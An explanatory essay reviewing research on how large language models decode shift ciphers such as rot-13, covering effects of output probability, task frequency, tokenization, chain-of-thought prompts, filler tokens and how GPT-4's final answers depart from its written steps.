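A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it decoded ciphers. GPT-3.5 scored 21% on rot-13, while Llama 3, a later and probably stronger model overall, scored almost zero. GPT-4 and Claude 3 were both leading models of their time, but their results on rare shifts were quite different. Ranking the five models by general ability and treating that as a ranking by size would therefore be a misleading way to judge how size affects decoding.

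Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 also did poorly at translating English into Pig Latin, which moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds *-ay*, so *frogs* becomes *ogsfray*. Both models scored near 0% on Pig Latin and on an invented variant that adds *-uv* instead, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 did much better on Pig Latin than on the variant. A lack of cipher examples in training might explain Llama 3's and Gemini 1.0's low cipher scores, but their trouble seems to extend to other kinds of exact rewriting, at least when they have to answer directly.

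Training after the next-word stage might also explain some of the differences between families. Developers usually then train a model to follow instructions, and a family could have an advantage if its developers included ciphers or similar puzzles at this stage. McCoy and colleagues did not study this stage, but they did check whether more examples in the prompt would remove the effects of probability. With several solved examples, models were still influenced by how common the task was and how probable the text was.

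Another Claude 3 result suggests that the frequency of a task and the probability of its answer can have separate effects. When Claude 3 formed words from the first letters of other words, the probability of the resulting word had no significant effect (P = 0.38). With 1,000 examples per condition, a large effect would probably have shown up. Yet Claude 3 was much better at joining first letters than at joining second letters, which is a far less common task. A later model might therefore close either the probability gap or the frequency gap on ciphers without closing the other.

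### Tokenizers as a rival explanation

Different families use different tokenizers. Some models might therefore do worse at ciphers because they encode less information about the letters in their tokens, or because their tokenizers split ciphertext in ways that make it harder to decode.

For the journal version, McCoy and colleagues gave five models a spelling test and concluded that all five robustly encode the spelling of their tokens. *Linear encoding of character level information in GPT-J*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found similar evidence inside GPT-J, an older open model. It uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover letter information from the numbers that represent each token.

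In the acronym task, all five models were much better at joining first letters than second letters, so even Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 could pick out some letters without writing intermediate steps. They therefore can't have failed at ciphers because of a complete inability to identify letters.

However, spelling a familiar word is much easier than decoding one. In direct decoding, the model has to combine letters from several ciphertext fragments, shift them all, and produce the plaintext word without writing any intermediate steps. The fragments rarely line up with the words or word pieces it must produce, and how much harder this makes decoding may depend on the tokenizer. The spelling test doesn't measure this effect, so tokenization could still explain part of the difference between Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0.

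Tokenization is much less likely to explain why a single model decodes one shift better than another. Claude 3 used the same tokenizer for rot-12 and rot-13, both of which turn English into gibberish, and the regressions controlled for text length. The tokenizer could produce the peak at rot-13 only if it split rot-13 text more helpfully than text in other shifts. This could happen to a small extent, because developers build tokenizers from strings that are common in text, and rot-13 is the most common shift cipher online. But rot-13 would then still owe its advantage to being common, and the tokenizer would be one of the ways frequency affects accuracy.

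## Chain-of-thought prompts with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, either by asking for them or by showing a worked example. People usually decode shift ciphers by hand in a similar way, writing down one letter at a time. With direct prompting, the models had to give the plaintext immediately, so they may have learned a general method that they couldn't carry out without intermediate steps. If that was the only cause of the probability and frequency gaps, chain-of-thought prompting should eliminate them.

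### Sentences, letter by letter

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues compared the basic prompt from their direct tests with two others on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The step-by-step prompt adds "Make sure to think step by step" without describing the steps. The chain-of-thought prompt shows the example "Fgnl urer!" decoded over ten numbered lines, one for each character including the space and the exclamation mark, and then includes an instruction to decode the new message one letter at a time.

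They chose this layout after informally trying several. One alternative moved the whole sentence back one place at a time, so that *Fgnl* became *Efmk*, then *Delj*, and eventually *Stay*. They expected this to work best, but a letter-by-letter layout did better, possibly because copying out a 99-character sentence 13 times gives a model many chances to make a mistake.

The new prompts improved decoding substantially, but accuracy still peaked at rot-13 and was still higher on rot-1 and rot-3 than on rot-2. The models also continued to decode likely sentences more accurately than unlikely ones. For GPT-4, the effect of plaintext probability was highly significant with letter-by-letter steps (p < 10⁻⁸), as it had been without them. McCoy and colleagues present the accuracies as curves and ran these significance tests only on GPT-4, so the evidence for GPT-3.5 is weaker.

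GPT-4's advantage on rot-13 over the rarer rot-2 shrank with the letter-by-letter prompt, where the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.22). It was still clear with the step-by-step prompt (p < 10⁻⁴). With 100 sentences per shift, a gap of about 10 points could go undetected, but one as wide as the original 49 points could not. GPT-4 still decoded rot-13 better than rot-12 (p < 10⁻⁴). Written steps may let GPT-4 count through the alphabet, which would explain these results. Counting can make up for rot-2's rarity because it takes only two places per letter, while rot-12 takes twelve.

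The same prompts didn't help with encoding and appear to have made it less accurate. Shifting a letter forward is no harder than shifting it back, so the difference may come from what happens after a mistake. A model that gets one letter wrong while decoding can often still recognise the English word, but encoded text is gibberish, so a wrong letter doesn't stand out.

Written steps also don't help if the letters in them are wrong. In one of the rot-10 tests in OpenAI's chat interface, GPT-4 started listing letters without being asked. The first ciphertext word was *Dryco*, which decodes to *Those*, but GPT-4 decoded the letters as A, i, m, w and e, getting only the last one right.

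### Seven-letter words in five bins

Testing with whole sentences makes it hard to find where decoding goes wrong, because one answer depends on about 80 letters and the model can guess some words from their neighbours. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore tested single seven-letter words, each made by joining a three-letter token from GPT-4's vocabulary to a four-letter one, so *mariner* is *mar* plus *iner*. Every plaintext therefore has the same length in letters and in GPT-4's tokens. Most such combinations aren't words, which gave the researchers plenty of very improbable strings.

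Each string's score is the probability that GPT-2 gives it after *The word is* and an opening quotation mark. The score also includes the probability of the closing quotation mark, which marks the end of the word. The strings are grouped into five bins centered on equally spaced log probabilities, so the typical probability falls by about the same factor from one bin to the next. The top bin contains ordinary words such as *mariner*, *shrines* and *paywall*, and the bottom bin contains strings such as *xcbrouw* and *levjspx*.

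Each bin has 150 words. Prabhakar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 of them and kept the other 50 to check a statistical model of its errors. With five bins and 25 shifts, GPT-4 had 12,500 words to decode for each kind of prompt.

The study used the same versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as McCoy and colleagues did, and added Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. All three models ran at a temperature of 0 with a limit of 200 tokens per answer. The study used strong models because they benefit greatly from written steps, follow the format of the example and rarely miscopy a letter. This choice limits careless errors in the results, but it leaves no weak model for comparison.

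### Four ways to ask

The demonstration in every prompt is the word *stay* or its equivalent in numbers. The table shows how each prompt treats it in rot-13.

| Prompt | What the demonstration adds | How it treats the first letter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | nothing beyond the solved word | no separate step |
| Letter steps | one line per letter | f → s |
| Arithmetic | a number for every letter and a formula | f → (5 − 13) mod 26 = 18 → s |
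| Number sequence | the formula, with numbers instead of letters | 5 → (5 − 13) mod 26 → 18 |

In rot-13, *shrines* becomes *fuevarf*. With the letter-step prompt, a model should write seven numbered lines that turn f into s, u into h, e into r, v into i, a into n, r into e and f into s, followed by the whole word on a last line. The model must have learned the alphabet well enough to turn u into h without help.

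The arithmetic prompt removes that need by listing each letter's number and giving the decoding formula. For example, with a shift of 13, the letter u (20) decodes to 20 − 13 = 7, which is h.

The number-sequence prompt uses numbers instead of letters. Its demonstration converts 5, 6, 13, 11, the numbers for the letters in *fgnl*, to 18, 19, 0, 24, the numbers for those in *stay*. Mathematically, this is the same task as decoding the word.

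### GPT-4's accuracy on words

When GPT-4 answered directly, it scored zero on most shifts, as it had on sentences. Prompting it to work letter by letter raised its average accuracy to 32%. On the number sequences, it was nearly perfect at every shift, and most of its few failures occurred because it added extra working and ran out of tokens.

The 32% average covers large differences between bins. Prabhakar and colleagues give counts for two shifts, from which these accuracies follow.

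| Shift | Most likely words | Least likely strings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| rot-4 | 53% | 8% | 45 points |
| rot-13 | 70% | 26% | 44 points |

GPT-4's accuracy gap between likely words and unlikely strings was almost the same in percentage points for both shifts. Its odds of success were about 7 times as high on likely words as on unlikely strings in rot-13, and about 13 times as high in rot-4. With 100 words per score, the difference between those two ratios could easily be noise. GPT-4 also scored 17 or 18 points higher on rot-13 than on rot-4 in both bins, although rot-13 moves each letter more than three times as far.

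Prabhakar and colleagues also report that GPT-4's rot-13 accuracy fell from 30.0% at a temperature of 0 to 0.33% at a temperature of 1. They argue that a system applying exact rules would put all its probability on the correct next token, so temperature would make no difference. The drop supports their view that GPT-4's steps are noisy, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the study's other results. For all five bins to average 30%, the three middle bins would have to average about 18%, which is below the accuracy for the least likely bin. An accuracy of 0.33% is one correct answer in 300, but the five bins contain 500 words. The two figures probably come from a different set of examples, so they are not a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

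### What the number task shows

GPT-4 could evidently subtract a shift and wrap around at 26 several times in a row without a mistake. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that it had the core reasoning abilities needed to decode shift ciphers, and that it would have scored perfectly on letters too if the written steps had led it to apply the rule exactly.

It seems well established that GPT-4 can do the arithmetic. Why it failed with letters is less clear, because the number task removes several difficulties at once. The model doesn't have to match letters to numbers, pick letters out of ciphertext tokens, or join seven letters into a word. Number sequences also contain no familiar words, so GPT-4 has much less of a prior to pull it towards a wrong answer. The number prompt also states the formula, which the letter-step prompt does not.

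The arithmetic prompt keeps the letters but supplies the formula and the letter numbers. GPT-4 did better with it than with letter steps, so part of its trouble was probably finding the right letter without help. But its accuracy still peaked at rot-13. Subtracting 13 is no easier than subtracting 12, so GPT-4 can't have been relying on the arithmetic alone.

### Hidden letters and wrong examples

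Written steps might help because the model can read the letters back when it writes its answer, or because the extra length allows more internal computation. To separate these explanations, Prabhakar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write out the same steps with an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In a second version, the prompt showed the example first with its letters visible and then with asterisks, and told the model to think about each letter without writing it down.

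In both versions, GPT-4 did about as badly as when it answered directly. It needed the letters written out to do better. Many of its wrong answers were words like *encryption*, *decoded* and *Instagram*, similar to the cipher-related errors it made on rot-2 sentences.

GPT-4 needed correct letters in the example much less. Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the decoded letters in the demonstration with random ones, so that f became w and g became a, and its accuracy stayed about the same. It also stayed about the same when the prompt described rot-13 but the example used rot-14. GPT-4 seems to have taken the layout from the example and the shift from the description. (Rot-13 is also the shift for which it would least need a correct example, so a rarer shift would have been a harder test.)

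### Why accuracy dips and recovers

With letter steps, GPT-4's accuracy falls as the shift grows from 1 to 12, jumps at 13, and then recovers towards 25. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the fall and recovery to noisy reasoning. They suppose that the model decodes each letter by moving through the alphabet one place at a time, with a small chance of error at each move. These moves happen inside the model as it writes each line, so the number of lines is the same for every shift.

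Suppose, using invented numbers, that each move fails 1% of the time. In rot-1, a seven-letter word needs 7 moves, so the model gets it right 0.99⁷, or 93%, of the time. In rot-12 it needs 84 moves, and accuracy drops to 43%. In rot-25, a model that could only move backwards would need 175 moves and score 17%, while one that could also move forwards would need only 7 and score 93% again. GPT-4's recovery at the high shifts therefore suggests that it used both directions, so that the difficulty of rot-k depends on the smaller of k and 26 − k.

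GPT-4's mistakes support this. For each letter it wrote, Prabhakar and colleagues calculated the shift that would have made the letter correct, and they plotted the results for rot-20 to rot-23. These shifts clustered around the right shift and around 26 minus that shift. In rot-20, for instance, the ciphertext letter u stands for a, which is 20 places back or 6 places forward. A model that confuses the two and moves 6 places back writes o. Random errors would have been spread more evenly.

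The dip and recovery in GPT-4's accuracy could come from counting through the alphabet or from learned associations between nearby letters. Text that lists or orders letters would strengthen the associations between the closest letters most, so accuracy would also fall with distance. Either way, the dip and recovery show that working letter by letter made GPT-4 usable on rare shifts such as rot-25, where it had almost always failed when answering directly.

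### The regression

Distance, shift frequency and plaintext probability all vary together in these results, so Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's answers. It predicts the log-odds of a correct answer as

β₀ + β₁·(ciphertext log probability) + β₂·(plaintext log probability) + β₃·(shift frequency) + β₄·k + β₅·min(k, 26 − k).

The shift frequencies are the C4 counts from the 2023 study. The significant predictors were plaintext probability, shift frequency, k and min(k, 26 − k), each with p < 10⁻¹⁵; ciphertext probability was not among them. The fitted curve follows the main rises and falls in GPT-4's accuracy, but not every detail.

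If the regression included min(k, 26 − k) but not k, the predicted curve would be symmetrical, and rot-1 and rot-25 would be equally hard apart from any difference in frequency. The term for k makes the curve asymmetrical. Each extra place changes the log-odds by β₄ + β₅ up to 13, and by β₄ − β₅ after that. Both k and the shorter distance matter, which suggests that GPT-4 did not always shift letters in the shorter direction.

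With 12,500 answers, even a modest effect can produce a tiny p-value. The p-values also overstate the evidence about shifts because the answers aren't independent. GPT-4 decoded the same 500 words at every shift, and testing more words would still leave only 25 shifts to compare. The frequency estimate depends heavily on rot-13, which is much more common than the other shifts. The comparison of plaintexts is more reliable because it uses 500 different words.

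### The peak at 13

Rot-13 is the best test of the effect of frequency in this study, because the other common shifts, rot-1 and rot-3, are also easy to count. With letter steps and with the arithmetic prompt, GPT-4 was more accurate on rot-13 than on any other shift. When it decoded sentences without written steps, it was less accurate on rot-13 than on rot-1 and rot-3. The two tests use different material, so the written steps may not have caused the reversal.

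Prabhakar and colleagues attribute GPT-4's peak at rot-13 to memorisation, meaning that the model had seen so much rot-13 text that it could partly recall the answers. The symmetry of rot-13 could again explain the peak instead, because shifting 13 letters in either direction gives the same result. GPT-4 did confuse the two directions at high shifts, and if it also did so at rot-12, the confusion would have lowered its accuracy there but not at rot-13.

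However, that advantage could only come from more accurate written letters, and most of GPT-4's correct answers on likely rot-13 words followed steps with at least one wrong letter. GPT-4 must have reached those answers some other way. Guessing a likely word from a few correct letters would work for any shift, but GPT-4 reached the right answer despite wrong letters in more cases on rot-13 than on rot-4. Memorisation is therefore the better explanation for at least part of the peak.

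### Claude 3 and Llama 3.1

Prabhakar and colleagues found the same three effects in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. With letter steps, both models did better on likely words than on unlikely strings, did worse as the distance grew, and had a peak in accuracy at rot-13. They therefore used only GPT-4 for the regression and the more detailed tests.

The paper plots accuracy by shift for Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, with shading to show the difference between the most and least likely bins, but it gives an average only for GPT-4. The comparison below therefore covers only the direction of each effect.

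| Model and material | Effect of letter steps | Peak at rot-13? | Likely plaintexts better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, sentences | higher accuracy | yes | yes |
| GPT-4, sentences | higher accuracy | yes | yes |
| GPT-4, words | from near zero on most shifts to 32% on average | yes | yes, 70% against 26% in rot-13 |
| Claude 3 Opus, words | higher accuracy | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, words | higher accuracy across the shifts | yes | yes |

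Models from three companies show the same effects, so the effects are unlikely to be peculiar to OpenAI's training. This agreement is little evidence of which family has the narrowest gap, because ranking the families would require each bin's accuracy at each shift. Prabhakar and colleagues have released their word lists and all the models' outputs, which would allow that comparison.

Llama 3.1 wrote out reasoning even when the prompt didn't ask for any, which Prabhakar and colleagues attribute to its training on chain-of-thought data. Its "direct" scores therefore reflect some written reasoning, so the improvement from the letter-step prompt understates how much writing steps helped.

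Llama 3.1 405B did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scored near zero on sentences, but this may not be due to its size. It is nearly six times as large, but it is also a later version with different training, it wrote out its steps, and it had to decode seven letters instead of about 80.

### Words are not short sentences

Shortening the text from 80 letters to 7 greatly raises accuracy by itself. If GPT-4 decoded each letter independently, its 32% accuracy on 7-letter words would mean it got about 85% of letters right. At that rate, it would decode an entire 80-letter sentence correctly about twice in a million attempts.

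Real sentences are easier to decode than single words because each word helps to predict the others. Spaces and punctuation also mark where words begin and end, and a single lower-case word lacks these cues. The cues help most with ordinary sentences, so moving from words to sentences could widen the probability gap even with the same model and cipher.

The unlikely items also differ. The low-probability sentences are real words in a scrambled order, so a model can still use its knowledge of English spelling to decode each word. That knowledge doesn't help with strings such as *xcbrouw*, and almost any real word is a more probable answer. GPT-4's gap was 38 points for direct answers on rot-13 sentences and 44 points with letter steps on rot-13 words, but this doesn't show that written steps made it more sensitive to probability. McCoy and colleagues' test of all three prompts on the same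 sentences is the fairer comparison.

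## How GPT-4's final answers depart from its written steps

With the letter-step prompt, GPT-4 writes seven lines, each ending in one decoded letter, and then joins the letters into a word on a last line. A wrong answer can come from decoding a letter incorrectly or from joining correct letters incorrectly. To separate these errors, Prabhakar and colleagues ignored GPT-4's final word, joined the seven decoded letters, and counted how often the result matched the plaintext. They call this written-step accuracy "faithful accuracy".

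The comparison of final answers with written steps covers only GPT-4. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 had similar trends in overall accuracy, but they may go wrong at a different stage.

### Steps and answers for rot-4 and rot-13

The paper reports full counts for two shifts, each covering the 100 most likely words and the 100 least likely strings. The last two columns below are sums of these counts.

| Shift and plaintexts | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong | Written-step accuracy | Final accuracy |
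|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rot-4, likely | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 | 26% | 53% |
| rot-4, unlikely | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 | 21% | 8% |
| rot-13, likely | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 | 16% | 70% |
| rot-13, unlikely | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 | 16% | 26% |

On rot-13, GPT-4 wrote seven correct letters in its steps for 16 of the 100 likely words and 16 of the 100 unlikely strings. Its final answers were right for 70 of the likely words and 26 of the unlikely strings, a 44-point gap that was absent from the steps. On rot-4, the gap was 5 points in the steps and 45 points in the answers. With 100 words per group, the 5-point gap could easily be noise.

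GPT-4 often gave the right final answer after writing at least one wrong letter in its steps, and it did so far more often for likely words than for unlikely strings. Among the rot-4 items with faulty steps, it answered correctly for 34 of 74 likely words (46%) but only 1 of 79 unlikely strings. The corresponding figures for rot-13 were 55 of 84 likely words (65%) and 19 of 84 unlikely strings (23%).

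GPT-4 also lost some answers after writing every letter correctly, more often for unlikely strings than for likely words. On rot-4 it lost 14 of 21 unlikely strings and 7 of 26 likely words. On rot-13 it lost 9 of 16 unlikely strings and 1 of 16 likely words. It gained more answers than it lost in every row except the unlikely strings on rot-4, where it gained one and lost 14.

Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate both kinds of departure with a made-up example in which GPT-4 writes the letters S, T, A and Z, then answers STAY because STAY is a word. If the plaintext was STAY, the answer corrects a mistake in the last letter. But if the plaintext was STAZ, GPT-4 had decoded every letter correctly and the answer introduces an error. GPT-4's preference for likely text helps in the first case and hurts in the second, much as it did when GPT-4 decoded whole sentences directly and turned *owl* into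 *own*.

The written letters show little effect of probability, which is a little surprising because GPT-4 can see the letters it has already written. After *m*, *a*, *r*, *i*, *n*, *e*, it could guess the *r* of *mariner* without decoding anything, but it couldn't do the same for *xcbrouw*. The equal scores on rot-13 suggest that it mostly didn't guess this way. One possible reason is the layout, which puts each decoded letter on its own numbered line next to a ciphertext letter, so the lines don't look much like a word being spelled. The samples are small, though, so a difference of up to about 10 points in written-step accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

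For a stronger model, more accurate steps might not narrow the accuracy gap between likely words and unlikely strings at all unless the model also became more likely to keep an odd-looking result in its final answer. Suppose a model wrote every letter correctly in its steps but still gave wrong final answers at the rates GPT-4 does after correct steps. On rot-13 it would score 15/16, or 94%, on likely words and 7/16, or 44%, on unlikely strings. On rot-4 it would score 73% and 33%. The gaps would be 50 and 40 points, about as wide as GPT-4's actual gaps. This is a rough calculation rather than a forecast, because the rates rest on as few as 16 words each and a model whose steps were always right might well learn to rely on them more.

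GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had a similar problem in a different test. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked it to write out a lookup table for the cipher and then the converted text. Its tables were 100% accurate, but for ordinary English its text was right only 10% of the time at a shift of 6 and 2% at a shift of 9, for encoding and decoding combined. A model that has written a lookup table still has to apply it to each letter of the message, so it has more work left than one that has written out seven decoded letters. But Musawi and Lu also found cases where GPT-4o wrote a correct chain of decoding steps and then a wrong answer.

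### Whether final answers are usually worse than the steps

Prabhakar and colleagues write that overall accuracy is "generally lower than faithful accuracy", with a larger drop for unlikely plaintexts. Their counts for rot-4 and rot-13 don't fit the first claim. For likely words, final accuracy is higher than written-step accuracy on both shifts (53% against 26% on rot-4, and 70% against 16% on rot-13). It is also higher for unlikely strings on rot-13. Accuracy drops only for unlikely strings on rot-4, from 21% to 8%.

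The general statement refers to a plot of both accuracies over all 25 shifts, so rot-4 and rot-13 could be exceptions. Rot-13 is an obvious candidate because it is so common, but rot-4 is harder to explain as an exception because it is rare and has no special symmetry. The plot's caption describes the same larger drop for unlikely strings, and in a poster on the work, Prabhakar and colleagues describe the individual steps in the plot as usually correct.

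Part of the conflict may come from the difference between letter accuracy and word accuracy. If errors in the seven letters of a word are independent, a written-step accuracy of 16% means that about 77% of letters are right, and 26% means about 82%. Individual letters would then be "usually correct" even though most seven-letter chains contain a mistake. But the plotted lines show the accuracy of the joined letters, so this doesn't fully explain the conflict.

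A simple misprint doesn't explain the discrepancy either. If the table's rows and columns were swapped, final accuracy would be lower than written-step accuracy in three of the four cases, which would fit the general statement. But accuracy on unlikely rot-4 strings would then rise from 8% in the written steps to 21% in the final answers, and on rot-13 the likely words would show the larger drop. The printed layout also gives final accuracies of 26% and 70% on rot-13, matching the paper's abstract.

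The plot's caption and the table differ on whether accuracy on likely words falls a little or rises a lot between the written letters and the final answer. The released outputs should settle which is right for the other 23 shifts. The disagreement matters less for the probability gap, because both show unlikely strings faring worse than likely words at that stage.

### Why rot-13 rescues more faulty steps

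GPT-4 corrected faulty steps more often on rot-13 than on rot-4, for both likely and unlikely plaintexts. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that on rot-13 it could either use the letters it had written or decode the ciphertext directly from memory, so it could still reach the right answer when the written letters were wrong. On rot-4, it may have had only the written letters to use.

The unlikely strings are the best evidence for this. A model that has written *mariner* with one or two wrong letters can often guess the word, whatever the shift, but it can't guess a string like *xcbrouw*. If the plaintext is STAZ and GPT-4 mistakenly writes S, T, A, Y, the written letters and the preference for real words both point to STAY. GPT-4 can recover the Z only by using the ciphertext again, which is FGNM in rot-13. It made this kind of correction 19 times on rot-13 and once on rot-4, a difference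 far too large to be chance.

In its written steps, GPT-4 got the letters right for 16% of words in each bin on rot-13, against 26% and 21% on rot-4, as we'd expect if letters further away are harder to find. Yet its final answers were 17 or 18 percentage points more accurate on rot-13, so here too the advantage of the more common shift appears only in the final answer.

A rival explanation is that the mistakes on rot-4 were harder to repair. GPT-4 sometimes confused a shift of k with one of 26 − k, as it did in the letters it wrote out for rot-20 to rot-23. In rot-20, *mariner* becomes *gulchyl*. Moving each letter 6 places forward recovers the word, but moving 6 places back gives *aofwbsf*, which has every letter wrong. If GPT-4 makes this mistake on the third letter alone, it writes *mafiner*, which is easy to correct. The mistake can't affect rot-13, because moving 13 places forward or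 back gives the same letter.

GPT-4 also confused the direction of the shift with the arithmetic prompt, even though that prompt states the decoding formula. The published plots cover only the four high shifts, so it is unknown whether this was common on rot-4. If GPT-4 often shifted every letter the wrong way on rot-4, that could partly explain why it didn't correct more of the likely words in its final answers. It doesn't explain the unlikely strings well, because guessing can't repair even one wrong letter in a string like *xcbrouw*.

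Other research makes a second route to the answer plausible. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2024 work by Dutta and colleagues, who looked inside models as they processed a chain of thought. They found that the models followed the written steps and used shortcuts at the same time, and that the two pathways merged in the later layers. Prabhakar and colleagues propose the same arrangement for rot-13, though the 2024 findings are not evidence that GPT-4 had such a shortcut for this cipher.

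The most direct test would be to give GPT-4 steps that already contain errors. An experimenter could encode the same plaintexts in rot-4 and rot-13, write the same wrong letters into both sets of steps, and ask only for the last line. The two sets of steps would then be equally hard to repair, but if GPT-4 has memorised how to decode rot-13, it should still recover more of the rot-13 plaintexts. As a control, the experimenter could remove the ciphertext from the prompt and the steps. GPT-4 would then have no ciphertext to decode from memory, so the advantage of rot-13 should disappear, but GPT-4 should still correct STAZ to STAY.

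An easier check would need no new answers from the model. GPT-4 also tried to decode the same words with the direct prompt, so one could see whether the rot-13 words it got right despite errors in its written steps are mostly ones it also got right without writing any steps.

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) used planted errors of this kind on arithmetic word problems. They took correct chains of thought from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, changed one number, and let the same model continue from there. They separated cases where the model pointed out the error from those where it reached the right answer without mentioning it. When GPT-4 recovers from an error in decoding a cipher, it does so without mentioning the error.

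All three models recovered more often when the planted number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. The larger error led GPT-4 to make more open corrections and fewer silent ones, while Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 made many more silent recoveries. Models from different companies can react differently to a mistake in their own steps even when their overall recovery rates move the same way, so Claude 3's cipher answers may not depart from its steps in the way GPT-4's do.

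### What the last line takes from the steps

On rot-13, GPT-4's final answers often differed from the letters it had decoded in its written steps. Tests that replaced those letters with asterisks showed that GPT-4 still needed them.

The two findings fit together if the final answer combines several weak sources of evidence. Suppose, with invented odds, that the written letters favour the right answer over its nearest rival by 10 to 1, a memorised route favours it by another 10 to 1, and the rival is 50 times as likely to occur in text. With either source alone, the rival would still be ahead by 5 to 1. With both, the right answer would be ahead by 100 to 50, or 2 to 1. Steps that contain a mistake can still be strong evidence, because five or six letters out of seven are usually correct.

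The asterisk prompts also rule out a simpler benefit of writing steps. Their lines still listed the ciphertext one letter at a time, as in "f -> *", so GPT-4 had the odd fragments of its tokenizer already split into single letters. That alone didn't raise its accuracy above the level of direct prompting. (One of the two prompts explained the asterisks as a way "to preserve secrecy", which may have encouraged wrong answers such as *encryption*.)

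GPT-4's accuracy barely changed when the steps in the demonstration contained random letters, although the demonstration's final answer does not match those letters. The steps give *w*, *a*, *b*, *i*, but the answer is "stay". A model that imitated this example closely would learn to disregard the letters in its own steps.

However, overall accuracy can't show whether both stages stayed the same. GPT-4 might have decoded letters slightly less accurately in its written steps but corrected more of the errors in its final answers. Scoring the steps separately under each prompt would reveal this.

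The result with asterisks may not hold for newer models. Prabhakar and colleagues note that it agreed with earlier work, in which models could use such uninformative text, called filler tokens, only after special training. However, Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, made to answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately, improved from 45% to 51% when filler such as counting numbers came before the answer.

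*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) also found that filler tokens helped open models. On a task that involves adding two facts, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots, and Kimi K2's rose from 27.3% to 35.6% with 50 counting tokens. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, where GPT-4's asterisks were.

However, *Think Fast* (2026) pooled results from many benchmarks for recent frontier models and found that filler had practically no effect, while repeating the question moderately helped GPT-5.4 and the Opus models. A newer model might decode a cipher somewhat better after writing a row of asterisks than GPT-4 did, but gains of 3 to 8 points on arithmetic are small compared with GPT-4's gain from writing the letters down.

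## OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason

Showing GPT-4 how to write out its steps helped it with rare shifts, but it still decoded likely plaintexts better than unlikely ones. Training a model to reason, rather than only prompting it to, might remove that bias. OpenAI says it trained o1 to use a chain of thought through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. In October 2024, McCoy and colleagues published tests of an early version of o1, o1-preview-2024-09-12.

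The researchers thought that training on reasoning might weaken the tendencies that come from predicting the next word. They also thought these tendencies might survive, because o1 had probably had a great deal of next-word training too, although OpenAI's description didn't say so.

They ran o1-preview at its default settings on the same sets of 100 sentences as before, but skipped the tasks with the most examples because the model was expensive. They could see its answers but not its reasoning, because OpenAI hid the chain of thought and reported only its length in tokens. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that users still paid for these hidden tokens. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview, so outsiders can no longer rerun the tests.

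### Likely and unlikely sentences in rot-13

O1-preview decoded 92% of the high-probability sentences and 47% of the low-probability ones. The table compares these scores with GPT-4's scores for direct answers.

| Rot-13 decoding | GPT-4, direct | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| High-probability sentences | 51% | 92% |
| Low-probability sentences | 13% | 47% |
| Gap in percentage points | 38 | 45 |
| Ratio of the odds of success | 7.0 | 13.0 |
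| Gap in log-odds | 1.94 | 2.56 |

O1-preview was much more accurate than GPT-4 on both sets, and it did nearly as well on shuffled sentences as GPT-4 had done on ordinary news. It improved more on likely sentences, where failures fell from 49 to 8 (84%), than on unlikely ones, where they fell from 87 to 53 (39%). McCoy and colleagues also found that o1-preview did better on likely outputs than on unlikely ones in three other tasks: decoding Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, and swapping each article with the word before it.

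The probability gap is 7 points wider for o1-preview than for GPT-4, but the difference could easily be noise. If the four accuracies come from independent samples of 100 sentences, the difference has a standard error of 8.3 points and a 95% interval from 9 points narrower to 23 points wider. In log-odds, the difference is 0.62 with a standard error of about 0.55. The samples overlap, so the true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, but not by enough to show which gap is wider.

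There is no sign that the gap shrank on either measure, and a large reduction in percentage points is unlikely. The two models differ little in log-odds. If o1-preview had kept GPT-4's odds ratio of 7 and still scored 47% on unlikely sentences, it would have scored 86% on likely ones instead of 92%.

The gap looks smaller when measured in errors per sentence. If errors fall at random through a sentence, an accuracy of *p* implies an average of −ln *p* errors per sentence. GPT-4 would then average 0.67 errors in a likely sentence and 2.04 in an unlikely one, and o1-preview 0.08 and 0.76. The number of extra errors in an unlikely sentence therefore halves, from about 1.4 to 0.7, even though the ratio rises from 3 to 9. This is weak evidence that the gap shrank, because a model that put a shuffled sentence back into a natural order would get the whole answer wrong through one decision rather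 than through random errors.

### Differences besides size

GPT-4 answered directly in this comparison, while o1-preview, which was trained differently, could write out its reasoning at length first. OpenAI has not published the size of either model. o1-preview's higher scores are evidence that reasoning helps, but they can't show how a larger model with the same training would perform.

GPT-4 prompted to work letter by letter would be a closer match for o1-preview. McCoy and colleagues tested that prompt in 2023 and found that plaintext probability still had a highly significant effect on GPT-4's performance. The effect therefore appears whether the model works in steps because of a prompt or because of its training. Isolating the effect of the training would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they had it.

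The models also ran at different settings, GPT-4 at a temperature of 0 and o1-preview at its defaults. If those defaults allowed more random choices, they could have lowered o1-preview's accuracy, perhaps more on unlikely sentences, where wrong words are more probable.

As with Claude 3 and Llama 3, the original news articles may have been in o1-preview's training text, which would widen its probability gap. But McCoy and colleagues had posted their sentences and the models' responses on GitHub in 2023. Training on those files could help o1-preview on all three sets, so any overall bias could go in either direction.

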